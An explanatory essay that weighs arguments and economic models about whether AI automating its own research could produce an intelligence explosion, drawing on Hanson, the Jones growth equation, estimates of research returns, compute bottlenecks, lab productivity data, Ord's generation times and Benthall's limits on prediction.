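Hanson expects superintelligence to require what industry required: thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in thousands of places to run it. He compared Bostrom's readers to someone in the year 1000 who knew that "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful, and that it involved iron and coal. Such a person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry in his workshop and then terrifies the town with it. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for doing many mental tasks well with many good modules, so he sees no one place where an inventor could improve it.

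The comparison is a better argument against a lone inventor conquering the world than against a larger group doing so. No blacksmith conquered the world with industry, but a few industrial countries did gain power over much of it. An AI company might resemble the blacksmith or the country, depending on how much of the necessary work it could do itself, including with its own AIs.

Hanson based his claim that architecture matters little partly on experience. He had spent nine years as an AI researcher, ending about twenty years earlier, and had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. Researchers mostly rediscovered variations on designs that others had already tried. He repeats the point in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a future economy of brain emulations, in a list of fifteen short reasons to doubt a local explosion. *Hanson on intelligence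 explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes the list in full. In it, Hanson adds that brains resemble bacteria, cities and economies, where "architecture matters less than a mass of capable detail". His view was a reasonable summary of AI as he had known it, but his experience predates the neural networks that later came to dominate the field.

Even if adult minds consist of modules, the modules may all come from one learning process. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two views of the brain. The first, evolved modularity, is that the mind is a "crowded zoo" of mostly inborn programs that evolved to solve particular problems, such as recognizing faces or watching for predators, and that learning plays a limited part in most of them. The second, the universal-learning view, is that one general learning process builds most of the specialized parts during a person's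 life.

Hanson discussed a version of this second view on an email list in 2016. In *sciam blog article*, Smigrodzki (2016) thought that genes determine the wiring of the midbrain and the structures below it in detail, but that the cortex most likely runs a fairly uniform algorithm, which also controls how the cortex rewires itself. Hanson agreed that some parts of the brain may be simple. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggested an intermediate view, that the closest thing to a module for general intelligence might be one for acquiring skills. This module would not be intelligent by itself, but it could generate specialized modules for whatever task came up.

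If something like that is true, a finished mind will contain many modules, as Hanson says, but improving the process that generates them will improve many at once. Hanson answered that learning is itself a collection of specific skills. He argued that to become much better at learning, a project would have to become much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small project. He also doubted that anyone could gain much by specializing in the general theory of innovation or intelligence.

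His case depends on this stronger claim about learning. It is fairly easy to show that brains and large programs have many parts, and Yudkowsky could accept that. It is much harder to show that no improvement in learning would reduce the work needed to produce most of those parts.

### What competition among firms can show

The fourth premise applies the reasoning from finance to software. If a cheap and very valuable improvement were widely known, some firm would already have made it, so most of those left should cost more than they earn. This is a good reason to doubt that a small project will find a long series of easy gains that everyone else has missed.

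But Hanson's premise that most possible improvements cost more than they earn is about costs at a given time, and an AI that can do research changes those costs. Suppose firms know of 10,000 possible improvements that would each earn $1 million, with costs spread evenly between nothing and $50 million. Firms make the 200 improvements that cost less than $1 million. If AI then cuts every cost to a tenth, they make 2,000, ten times as many, and most possible improvements still cost more than they earn. In practice, each improvement would probably earn less as more products improved, so the increase would be smaller. Even so, the premise can remain true through a period of very fast progress, provided that the firms share in it.

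Profit is also a poor measure of what an improvement is worth. Suppose an improvement costs $5 million and benefits its users by $20 million, but rivals copy it so quickly that its developer earns only $2 million. No firm will pay for it, although the world would be $15 million better off. The gap between profit and value could be especially large in AI research, where a module that customers hardly want may help researchers find the next one. A laboratory that uses its own tools gets this benefit even if it never sells them. Hanson's imaginary company UberTool planned to work this way.

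In *The Age of Em*, Hanson replies that research may be underfunded today, but not vastly so. He also points out that a firm which finds an improvement usually sells access to it and uses the money to fund its next projects. A secretive project would lack that income. Both points suggest that a single project is unlikely to find a large number of neglected improvements. They leave open how fast a whole industry could improve its modules once AI had made the work cheaper.

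### How far Hanson takes the conclusion

Hanson's conclusion applies only to a local explosion. He accepts that machines may do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and that the whole economy may grow much faster as a result. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson even expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, and thinks the earth's rulers will probably not be much like us.

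He also allows for one kind of sudden jump. A software emulation of a human brain that almost works is of little use, so the last step to a working one could bring a large gain at once. Nobody would have had to create the intelligence, because the emulation would copy all the modules that evolution and a person's education had already produced. An AI that learns from human writing also receives, in bulk, a great deal that other people discovered at their own expense. In both cases, giving a detail to a machine can cost far less than discovering it did.

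Hanson was much too cautious about timing. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and that the AI boom of the time looked no different from earlier ones. AI has since advanced far faster than that forecast implied. This counts against his estimate of how slowly the parts of intelligence accumulate. It is weaker evidence about how many parts there are, because investment and computing power also grew enormously, and an industry that spends more can develop those parts faster.

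In later statements, Hanson usually asks whether progress is "lumpy", meaning it comes in a few large pieces rather than many small ones. According to AI Impacts, he relied on studies of innovation, which show that most progress consists of many small advances and an occasional larger one. He also cited research on how often academics cite each paper, which suggests that progress is not lumpy in any field. Citations are a rough measure of progress, because a paper with ten times as many citations as another may have contributed a thousand times as much, or hardly more.

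*Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes Hanson's 2022 objection that the foom scenario requires being better to have more of a "lumpy conceptual essence" than he finds plausible. He added that recent machine learning systems were fairly close to each other in ability and were improving gradually. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) argued that foom needs a very lumpy advance that improves abilities broadly and that one project keeps secret for a long time. Each of these three features is rare among technologies, so all three together should be rarer still.

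How much rarer the combination is depends on whether the features tend to occur together. If each feature occurred independently in one technology in ten, one in a thousand would have all three. But a project has more reason to hide a discovery that is large and broad than one that is small and narrow. In AI, breadth and lumpiness may also have a common cause if the discovery is a better way of learning.

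Hanson added a link in *Irreducible Detail* to "thoughtful commentary" by Peter McCluskey, who blogs about investing and AI. In *AGI Timelines* (2016), a response to *The Age of Em*, McCluskey mostly agrees with Hanson's arguments against an intelligence explosion but considers them weaker than they appear. He most doubts the claim that better hardware makes better algorithms possible. Hanson inferred this from a finding that algorithms had improved about as fast as hardware had become cheaper. McCluskey points out that some other factor could be driving both, and gives Hanson less than a 50% chance of being right about this. He thinks most of the other fourteen reasons are probably true, but has trouble judging how much they matter. A reader of Muehlhauser's page similarly complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser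 agreed.

McCluskey also questions Hanson's method of estimating progress in AI, which was to ask experts about their own subfields and take the median answer. This method makes sense if AI needs success in many subfields, as a mind of many separate modules would, but less sense if one successful subfield can replace the others. McCluskey's example is genetic algorithms, programs that search for solutions by imitating natural selection, which already looked fairly obsolete beside neural networks in 2016. When one method replaces several others, nobody has to work out the details that would have perfected them. A better method may therefore need far fewer details than current methods do.

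### A small model of costly details

The disagreement is easier to examine with an explicit model. The one below is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its parameters. Let n be the number of details an AI has acquired and let its intelligence be

I = n^g

With g = 0.5, doubling intelligence takes four times as many details, so the model starts from a strongly Hansonian assumption. Next, let the cost of each new detail be proportional to I^(−m). The exponent m measures how much intelligence helps in acquiring details. If m is 0 it doesn't help at all, and if m is 1 an AI that is twice as intelligent gets each detail at half the cost. A project that spends a fixed budget then acquires details at the rate

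dn/dt = I^m = n^(gm)

in units chosen so that the rate is 1 when n is 1. The table takes g = 0.5 and starts with one detail.

| m | Cost of a detail after intelligence doubles | Intelligence over time | I at t = 1 | I at t = 1.9 | I at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | √(1 + t) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 | one half | 1 + t/2 | 1.5 | 1.95 | 6 |
| 2 | one quarter | e^(t/2) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 148 |
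| 3 | one eighth | 1/(1 − t/2) | 2 | 20 | none: I reaches infinity at t = 2 |

The required detail is equally large in every row, but the results range from growth that soon becomes very slow to an explosion. With m = 0, intelligence grows as the square root of time. With m = 1, it grows linearly, because the AI gets better at finding details only as fast as the remaining improvements get harder.

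The time each doubling takes depends on how many details it requires and what each costs. When g is 0.5, each doubling requires four times as many details as the one before. If the cost of a detail falls to an eighth over the same doubling, the next doubling takes half as long, but if the cost only halves, the next takes twice as long. An explosion therefore happens when the cost of a detail falls faster than the number of details needed rises, or when gm is greater than 1.

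The same condition follows from the growth equation for intelligence. Substituting one formula into the other gives

dI/dt = gI^(1 + m − 1/g)

so that r, the exponent that measures the feedback, is 1 + m − 1/g. Yudkowsky's "folding in" is the special case m = 1, in which a mind that is twice as intelligent does twice as much design work.

An explosion is harder to achieve if intelligence requires more details. If g were 0.1, doubling intelligence would take 1,024 times as many details, and an explosion would require each doubling to cut the cost of a detail more than a thousandfold. Hanson's view of minds therefore affects how likely an explosion is, but it sets no upper limit on growth without a claim about m.

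Hanson does hold views that amount to such a claim, including that people find it very hard to innovate new ways to innovate, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. McCluskey suspects that intelligence helps research more than Hanson thinks. He cites an estimate by the economist Garett Jones that raising a country's average IQ by 40 points would raise its productivity by 50%. Since AI research probably depends more on intelligence than truck driving does, McCluskey finds it fairly plausible that more intelligent emulations would more than double the speed of AI progress.

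Neither view gives a value for m. IQ scores rank people against each other, so "twice the IQ" has no clear meaning, and one increase in speed does not show whether the next gain in intelligence would bring as much. To estimate m, researchers would have to measure how the cost of an improvement changes over several rounds, on a scale where doubling has a clear meaning.

The model also assumes a fixed budget, but real budgets change. In a comment on Muehlhauser's page, J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, agreed with Hanson about foom but expected progress to accelerate because successful AI would attract money, as successful airplanes had. Aviation had almost no funding before 1910, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes. If the budget grew in proportion to I^b, the number of details would grow at the rate n^(g(m + b)). More funding would then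 have the same effect on speed as cheaper details. But this acceleration would need a growing supply of outside money, so it would not be self-sustaining.

A further complication is that some details may keep the same cost however intelligent the AI is. A chemist may have to wait for a reaction, and a medical researcher for patients to recover. Suppose that 5% of the details an AI needs are of this sort, that it can neither skip them nor use others in their place, and that every detail costs the same at the start. The average cost of a detail then becomes

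0.05 + 0.95I^(−m)

Even if intelligence made all the other details free, the average could not fall below a twentieth of its starting value, so the AI could never acquire details more than 20 times as fast as at the start. With g = 0.5 and m = 3, which produced an explosion before, the first four doublings now take about 1.1, 1.1, 2.6 and 9.7 units of time. In the long run, intelligence grows as the square root of time, as it did when m was 0, but with a higher multiplier.

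A smaller share of fixed-cost details delays this slowdown but does not prevent it. If only one detail in a thousand has a fixed cost, the first six doublings take about 1.0, 0.51, 0.30, 0.32, 0.83 and 3.1 units. The first three each take less time than the one before, as they would in an explosion, so an observer could not tell from their timing alone that growth was about to slow. Predicting the slowdown would require knowing which details intelligence cannot make cheaper and whether the AI can do without them.

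## What growth economics says about self-sustaining AI progress

When AI does research, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one but also uses up some of the easier discoveries. According to growth economists, an intelligence explosion happens only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of making new discoveries. Several economists have written this condition as an equation and estimated its terms from what they know of the AI industry. Many of their estimates are close to the boundary between an explosion and a slowdown.

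### The Jones equation

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Jones used A for an economy's stock of technology and L for the number of its researchers. The constant δ is each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some pursue the same ideas and all spend time coordinating.

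The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the percentage halves each time technology doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers, this is the basic growth equation with r equal to 1 − β. Since β is positive, r is below 1 and growth slows. As Ord recounts, Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to a growing population. Better technology supported more people, some of whom became researchers.

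AI could supply research labor much faster than population growth does. In the recent models, A usually stands for an AI's efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. If AI can do every part of the research as well as people can, the available labor is the computing power C multiplied by A. Replacing L with CA gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

The exponent rises from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β because a more efficient AI also means more researchers. With the stock of chips fixed, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would take a fixed group of human researchers 1.4 times as long as the last, but would take AI researchers only 0.8 times as long. If β were 1 instead, each doubling would take the human group twice as long as the last and the AI researchers 15% longer, so automation would help a great deal without causing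 an explosion.

The return to research, λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. An explosion requires it to exceed 1. Economists can estimate it from years when people did nearly all the research, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method assumes that AI researchers will face the same λ and β as people did.

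Hanson's costly details enter these models mainly through β. If each further improvement requires many more specific discoveries than the last, β is large and the return is low. As in the cost-of-detail model, the outcome depends on which of two things grows faster, here the difficulty of the work or the number of AIs doing it.

Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion of labor rather than of intelligence, because A determines how many researchers the chips can run, not how capable each one is. He thinks the equation may still give something like a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

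### How large the return has been

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the return in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They explain the idea with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

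For real software, Eth and Davidson relied largely on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate of the return was 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles. These figures mostly concern how efficiently programs reach a fixed level of performance. Eth and Davidson thought that better prompting, added tools and faster running might up to double the return, and that new capabilities might double it again. They settled on a range of about 1 to 4.

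They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while researchers had more computing power every year. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers could run fewer large experiments and could no longer make the easy discoveries that appear whenever someone first tries a larger scale of computing.

The boundary of 1 lies well inside this range, so the estimate makes an explosion plausible but does not show that one would happen. The estimate also depends heavily on the upward adjustments, which are informed guesses. Without them, halving the image-recognition figure of 1.4 would give 0.7, which is below the boundary and implies a fizzle.

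AI progress might be fast even if it slows over time. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and the return was 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software would improve about 30-fold in less than a year before slowing further. With a return of 3, the same four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives reasons to doubt that such growth could last. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research led to more than 40 new drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers doubled the capacity of their chips about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but their research productivity fell 18-fold over that time. Thorstad argues that research gets harder because of the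 nature of the problems, so replacing human researchers with AIs would not prevent the decline.

The Jones equation includes this effect as β, and the chip example shows how strong it can be without preventing an explosion. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore returned about 5 doublings of capacity. Forethought gives a similar figure for the graphics chips that AI uses. Chips could not do all the work of improving chips, and chipmakers also had to build ever more expensive factories. But if chips had been able to do all that work, the diminishing returns would have been too weak to stop the process from accelerating.

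Thorstad's other objections are harder to answer with a return above 1. He argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This is partly due to the choice of scale, such as Elo ratings, but the efficiency models still leave open how much more intelligent the AIs become. He also warns against assuming that fast growth will last. In 1960, when the world's population was growing faster than exponentially, a well-known model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

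Thorstad concludes that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that lacks the strong evidence it needs. But he defines an explosion as sustained growth that carries machines several orders of magnitude beyond people. If the return stayed above 1 for only five or six doublings, growth would fall short of that but would still multiply the AI workforce by about 30 or 60.

### Whether labor can replace experiments

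The equation so far treats labor as the only input to research, but AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and similar training runs rather than to the final training of its models. If AI made research labor abundant but the number of chips stayed the same, the computing power available for experiments could limit the pace of research.

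How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labor and computing power matter equally at first, and AI then multiplies the labor a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. Research effort rises about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2, tenfold if it is 1, and not quite twofold if it is 0.5. In the last case, effort could never more than double, however many AIs joined the work. Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

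Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the Jones equation. If labor and computing power are substitutes, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If they are complements, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, human researchers alone could eventually have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

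To estimate the elasticity, they collected data on headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and the computing power used for training at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If firms can easily substitute it for people, they should have greatly increased the computing power per employee.

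In the simpler of two versions of the model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power is 2.58. At that value, firms use about six times as much computing power per employee when wages double relative to the price of computing. The two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not by itself prevent an intelligence explosion.

The other version counts experiments rather than units of computing power. A laboratory with a larger model may need larger experiments to find out what will improve it, so cheaper chips do not necessarily allow more useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each firm's research computing power by the computing power it used for training, to get the number of nearly full-size experiments it could run. They then estimated an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. The true elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate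 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor adds nothing without extra experiments.

Data from the same firms thus support opposite conclusions, depending on how an experiment is defined. The version that uses raw computing power has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the training runs should not have changed the answer. Its estimate is also somewhat fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, just low enough to imply that the inputs are complements.

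The version with large experiments has a worse problem. Laboratories do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, although the purpose was to see how firms chose that number. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The estimate for OpenAI that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that research used several times as much computing power as the final training runs.

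Skilled researchers might also learn more from each experiment. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. AIs could catch errors before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as their models improved, because a fixed ability to do so raises the number of useful experiments only once.

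### Capability and efficiency

Research labor varies in quality as well as quantity. In the Jones equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Taken literally, the equation implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and builds a model without this implication.

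The model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of computing power. The numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed. The tasks are complements, so even a lot of work on one only partly makes up for too little on another.

Greater efficiency alone cannot sustain an acceleration. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and becomes so efficient that its labor on them is practically unlimited. People can then all work on the other 10%. Total research rises at most about 370-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, and at most tenfold if it is zero. This ceiling rises only as AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which some tasks become very cheap and the tasks that did not improve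 come to dominate the total cost.

Greater capability alone also fails to sustain progress. An AI that learns new tasks does not gain computing power, so its owners must spread the same AI labor over more tasks. Total research cannot exceed the combined output of the human and AI labor. If a laboratory has 1,000 people and its chips can do the work of another 1,000, then teaching the AI every research task can at most double the laboratory's research. To go further, the laboratory needs more efficient AIs, so that its chips can run more of them. Tadepalli compares these efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers.

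Efficiency and capability progress each have their own return, and an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. For efficiency, the return is the number of times AI labor doubles when total research doubles. For capability, it is the number of times the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks doubles when total research doubles. In the long run, the smaller return alone determines how growth behaves.

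To estimate the efficiency return, Tadepalli combined four studies of how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls. The study he considers most relevant uses the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Together, the four studies imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07.

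Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46% of its growth to software rather than more computing power. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The result is a capability return of 3.45.

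All these inputs are uncertain, so he also ran 200,000 simulations that drew each of them from a range of plausible values.

| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations with a return above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion therefore occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence rather than to express how likely each value is. If both kinds of progress have to be fast enough, looking at only one would make an explosion seem more likely than it is.

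Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations because it has grown only slightly faster than the workforce that produced it, so each doubling of research barely yields the doubling of AI labor needed for the next step. Time horizons have grown much faster. When AI takes over most of the remaining human tasks, people can also concentrate on the few left, which raises the ceiling more than proportionally. At the central estimates, doubling total research raises the ceiling about 11-fold but efficiency only about 2.1-fold.

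The speed of efficiency gains is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the speed exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, more than knowing everything else in the model would. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest gains and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Published estimates of the speed differ by a factor of ten, largely because researchers disagree about how much of the past gain would have occurred without larger training runs.

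The capability estimate may be less reliable than its size suggests, because the model uses METR's tasks to represent all of AI research and ranks their difficulty only by how long they take a person. A lab may have short tasks that AI still fails, such as judging which of two research directions is more promising. If AI kept failing even a few of these, the human share would stop shrinking at the assumed rate and capability would become the constraint.

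Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiments, so even a return well above 1 would not remove the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. Other factors it leaves out could make an explosion more likely. The model would count an AI with better research judgment than any person only as a more efficient worker, and it never reaches full automation.

### Speed-ups inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to report how much their own systems help. Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring of 2026 that Claude models made them about four times as productive. Its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

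These figures, which Cunningham and colleagues collected, measure different things. Lines of code don't measure discoveries, and the OpenAI figure measures what the company spends on AI assistance, not what it gains. People also misjudge their own productivity. In early 2025, a METR study found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Even when AI does speed up coding, research as a whole speeds up less. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the research goes only 1.6 times as fast.

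Anthropic also compared AI research choices made by its models with those made by its researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is more direct evidence that AI can help with judgment as well as coding, but it does not show how much faster research became.

Whether AI progress keeps accelerating on its own depends on how much the next improvement in AI adds to the speed-up, not on how large a one-time speed-up is. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much it would have to add, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' scores on many tests. Their calculation has three parts.

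The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and the computing power for experiments. The estimated return to research is therefore about 1, which means that each doubling of efficiency takes about twice as much research as the one before.

Greater efficiency then has to raise capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this elasticity at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the capability index.

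Finally, more capable models have to make research more productive. For the next doubling of efficiency to arrive sooner than the last, research must become more than twice as productive over those 4.5 points, or about 15% more productive per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

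The actual gain appears to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI was not clearly making engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it rose about 9% per point. At 15% per point, it would have risen more than ninefold. At 9%, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but the next doubling requires twice as much research. That doubling would therefore take about a third longer than the last, even if researchers never duplicated one another's work.

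Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would be only 4% per point. They conclude that AI progress was not accelerating by itself over this period.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose by 30% over the first eight points and tripled over the last eight. The average gain would still be about 9% per point, but the average over the last eight would be about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

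The threshold is also uncertain. One of the estimates they cite includes every stage of building a model and has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold only about 7% per point, below the estimated gain of 9%. Tadepalli's result also depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves, so measuring that speed better could reverse the conclusions of both calculations.

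Even if the condition held for a while, it might later fail. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, which could produce a "growth spurt". If a training run consists of two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the whole run still costs about half as much as before, nearly all of it for the other process. Progress on some parts also has a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

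Revenue could also speed up AI progress. More capable AI brings in money for more chips and data, which make the next AI more capable. When Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop, its strength adds to that of the others, so software feedback that is too weak alone could still contribute to an acceleration. This would be slower than a software intelligence explosion, because someone has to build the chips and the power supply.

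### How long each round takes

Most of these models, like the basic growth equation, ignore the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a better method for training a large model takes months to have an effect. Developing a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

Ord proves that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time per round shrinks toward zero fast enough. The proof depends on how many rounds fit into a given period. Suppose the rounds take 1 year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on. They become arbitrarily short, but the first 10,000 still take almost ten years, and the total time grows without limit. If they instead take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into a single year. Capability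 would then pass every finite level within that year even if each round added only the same small amount. But if every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so even enormous gains per round cannot make capability infinite.

Forethought thinks training times could keep falling. If an AI made training 30 times as efficient, its developers could use part of the gain to finish training in a third of the time and the rest to train a model ten times as large. Repeating this would make each round shorter than the last. Ord thinks such a process would soon reach a minimum time per round, because the fastest improvement loops change only a small part of what makes AI better. For example, an AI that keeps rewriting the software around the same model will probably run out of useful changes.

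A minimum time per round would not necessarily keep growth slow. Suppose each round makes an AI 10% more capable, and rounds shorten from six months to a minimum of one week. The AI's growth would rise from 21% a year to about 140-fold a year and stay there. Ord considers a path like this quite plausible, with growth accelerating while rounds shorten, then continuing exponentially at machine speed, and finally leveling off as the AI approaches some limit. If the gain per round also increased, growth could stay faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity.

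This also limits what we can learn from a measured return. In the standard growth equation the exponent never changes, so one good measurement would be enough to forecast growth. Ord allows the relation between capability and progress to change, so a return above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion but cannot confirm one. Growth of 10%, 20% and then 30% in successive months would look explosive, yet the same pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity. When the return is close to 1, small measurement errors also change the forecast greatly.

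In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that AI improving itself will probably not cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. He suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for a model's long initial training and its later training on tasks that a computer can score.

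## Can more thinking replace more information?

A self-improving AI can work out some of what it needs to know, but it has to observe the rest or learn it from someone who has. Greater intelligence makes it easier to work things out but may do much less to make observation easier. In the simple model of costly details, even a small share of details that never became easier to learn was enough to end an explosion.

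Theorems limit what any reasoner can learn from a given set of data. People and today's AIs probably learn far less than those limits allow, so the dispute is mostly about how much more a better reasoner could learn from the same data.

### What a predictor can improve by itself

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that a mind cannot get far by rewriting its own software. Benthall, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from an equation in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

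dI/dt = O/R

Here I is intelligence, O is the effort spent improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly. Benthall thinks recalcitrance could well rise, since a system would make the easy improvements first.

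To see whether it does, he looks at one task, prediction. Every kind of intelligence involves prediction, including skill at designing minds, so a system that cannot keep getting better at it cannot keep getting more intelligent. Benthall's predictor follows Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H)/P(D)

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. After one positive result, the chance that a patient has the disease is 15%. More thinking about the same numbers can't change that chance, but a second, independent positive test raises it to 77%.

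A predictor could improve four things. It could do the calculation more accurately, until it makes no errors, or faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It could also start from a better prior than the 1% it assumed before the test, but Benthall argues that it cannot choose one intelligently without evidence, which counts as data. Finally, it could get better data, which has no upper limit but requires interacting with the outside world. Rewriting its own software therefore improves only accuracy and speed, both of which are limited. Benthall concludes that regulators of computing hardware and data storage may have more influence on the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

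With a given prior and given data, neither a person nor a machine can improve on a correct use of Bayes's rule. But predictors may be far below this limit on accuracy, because applying the rule exactly can take too much computation. If a machine has 300 parts and each may be working or broken, there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A predictor that had to weigh them all separately would never finish. Practical predictors therefore approximate, and better approximations could bring large gains in accuracy for a long time.

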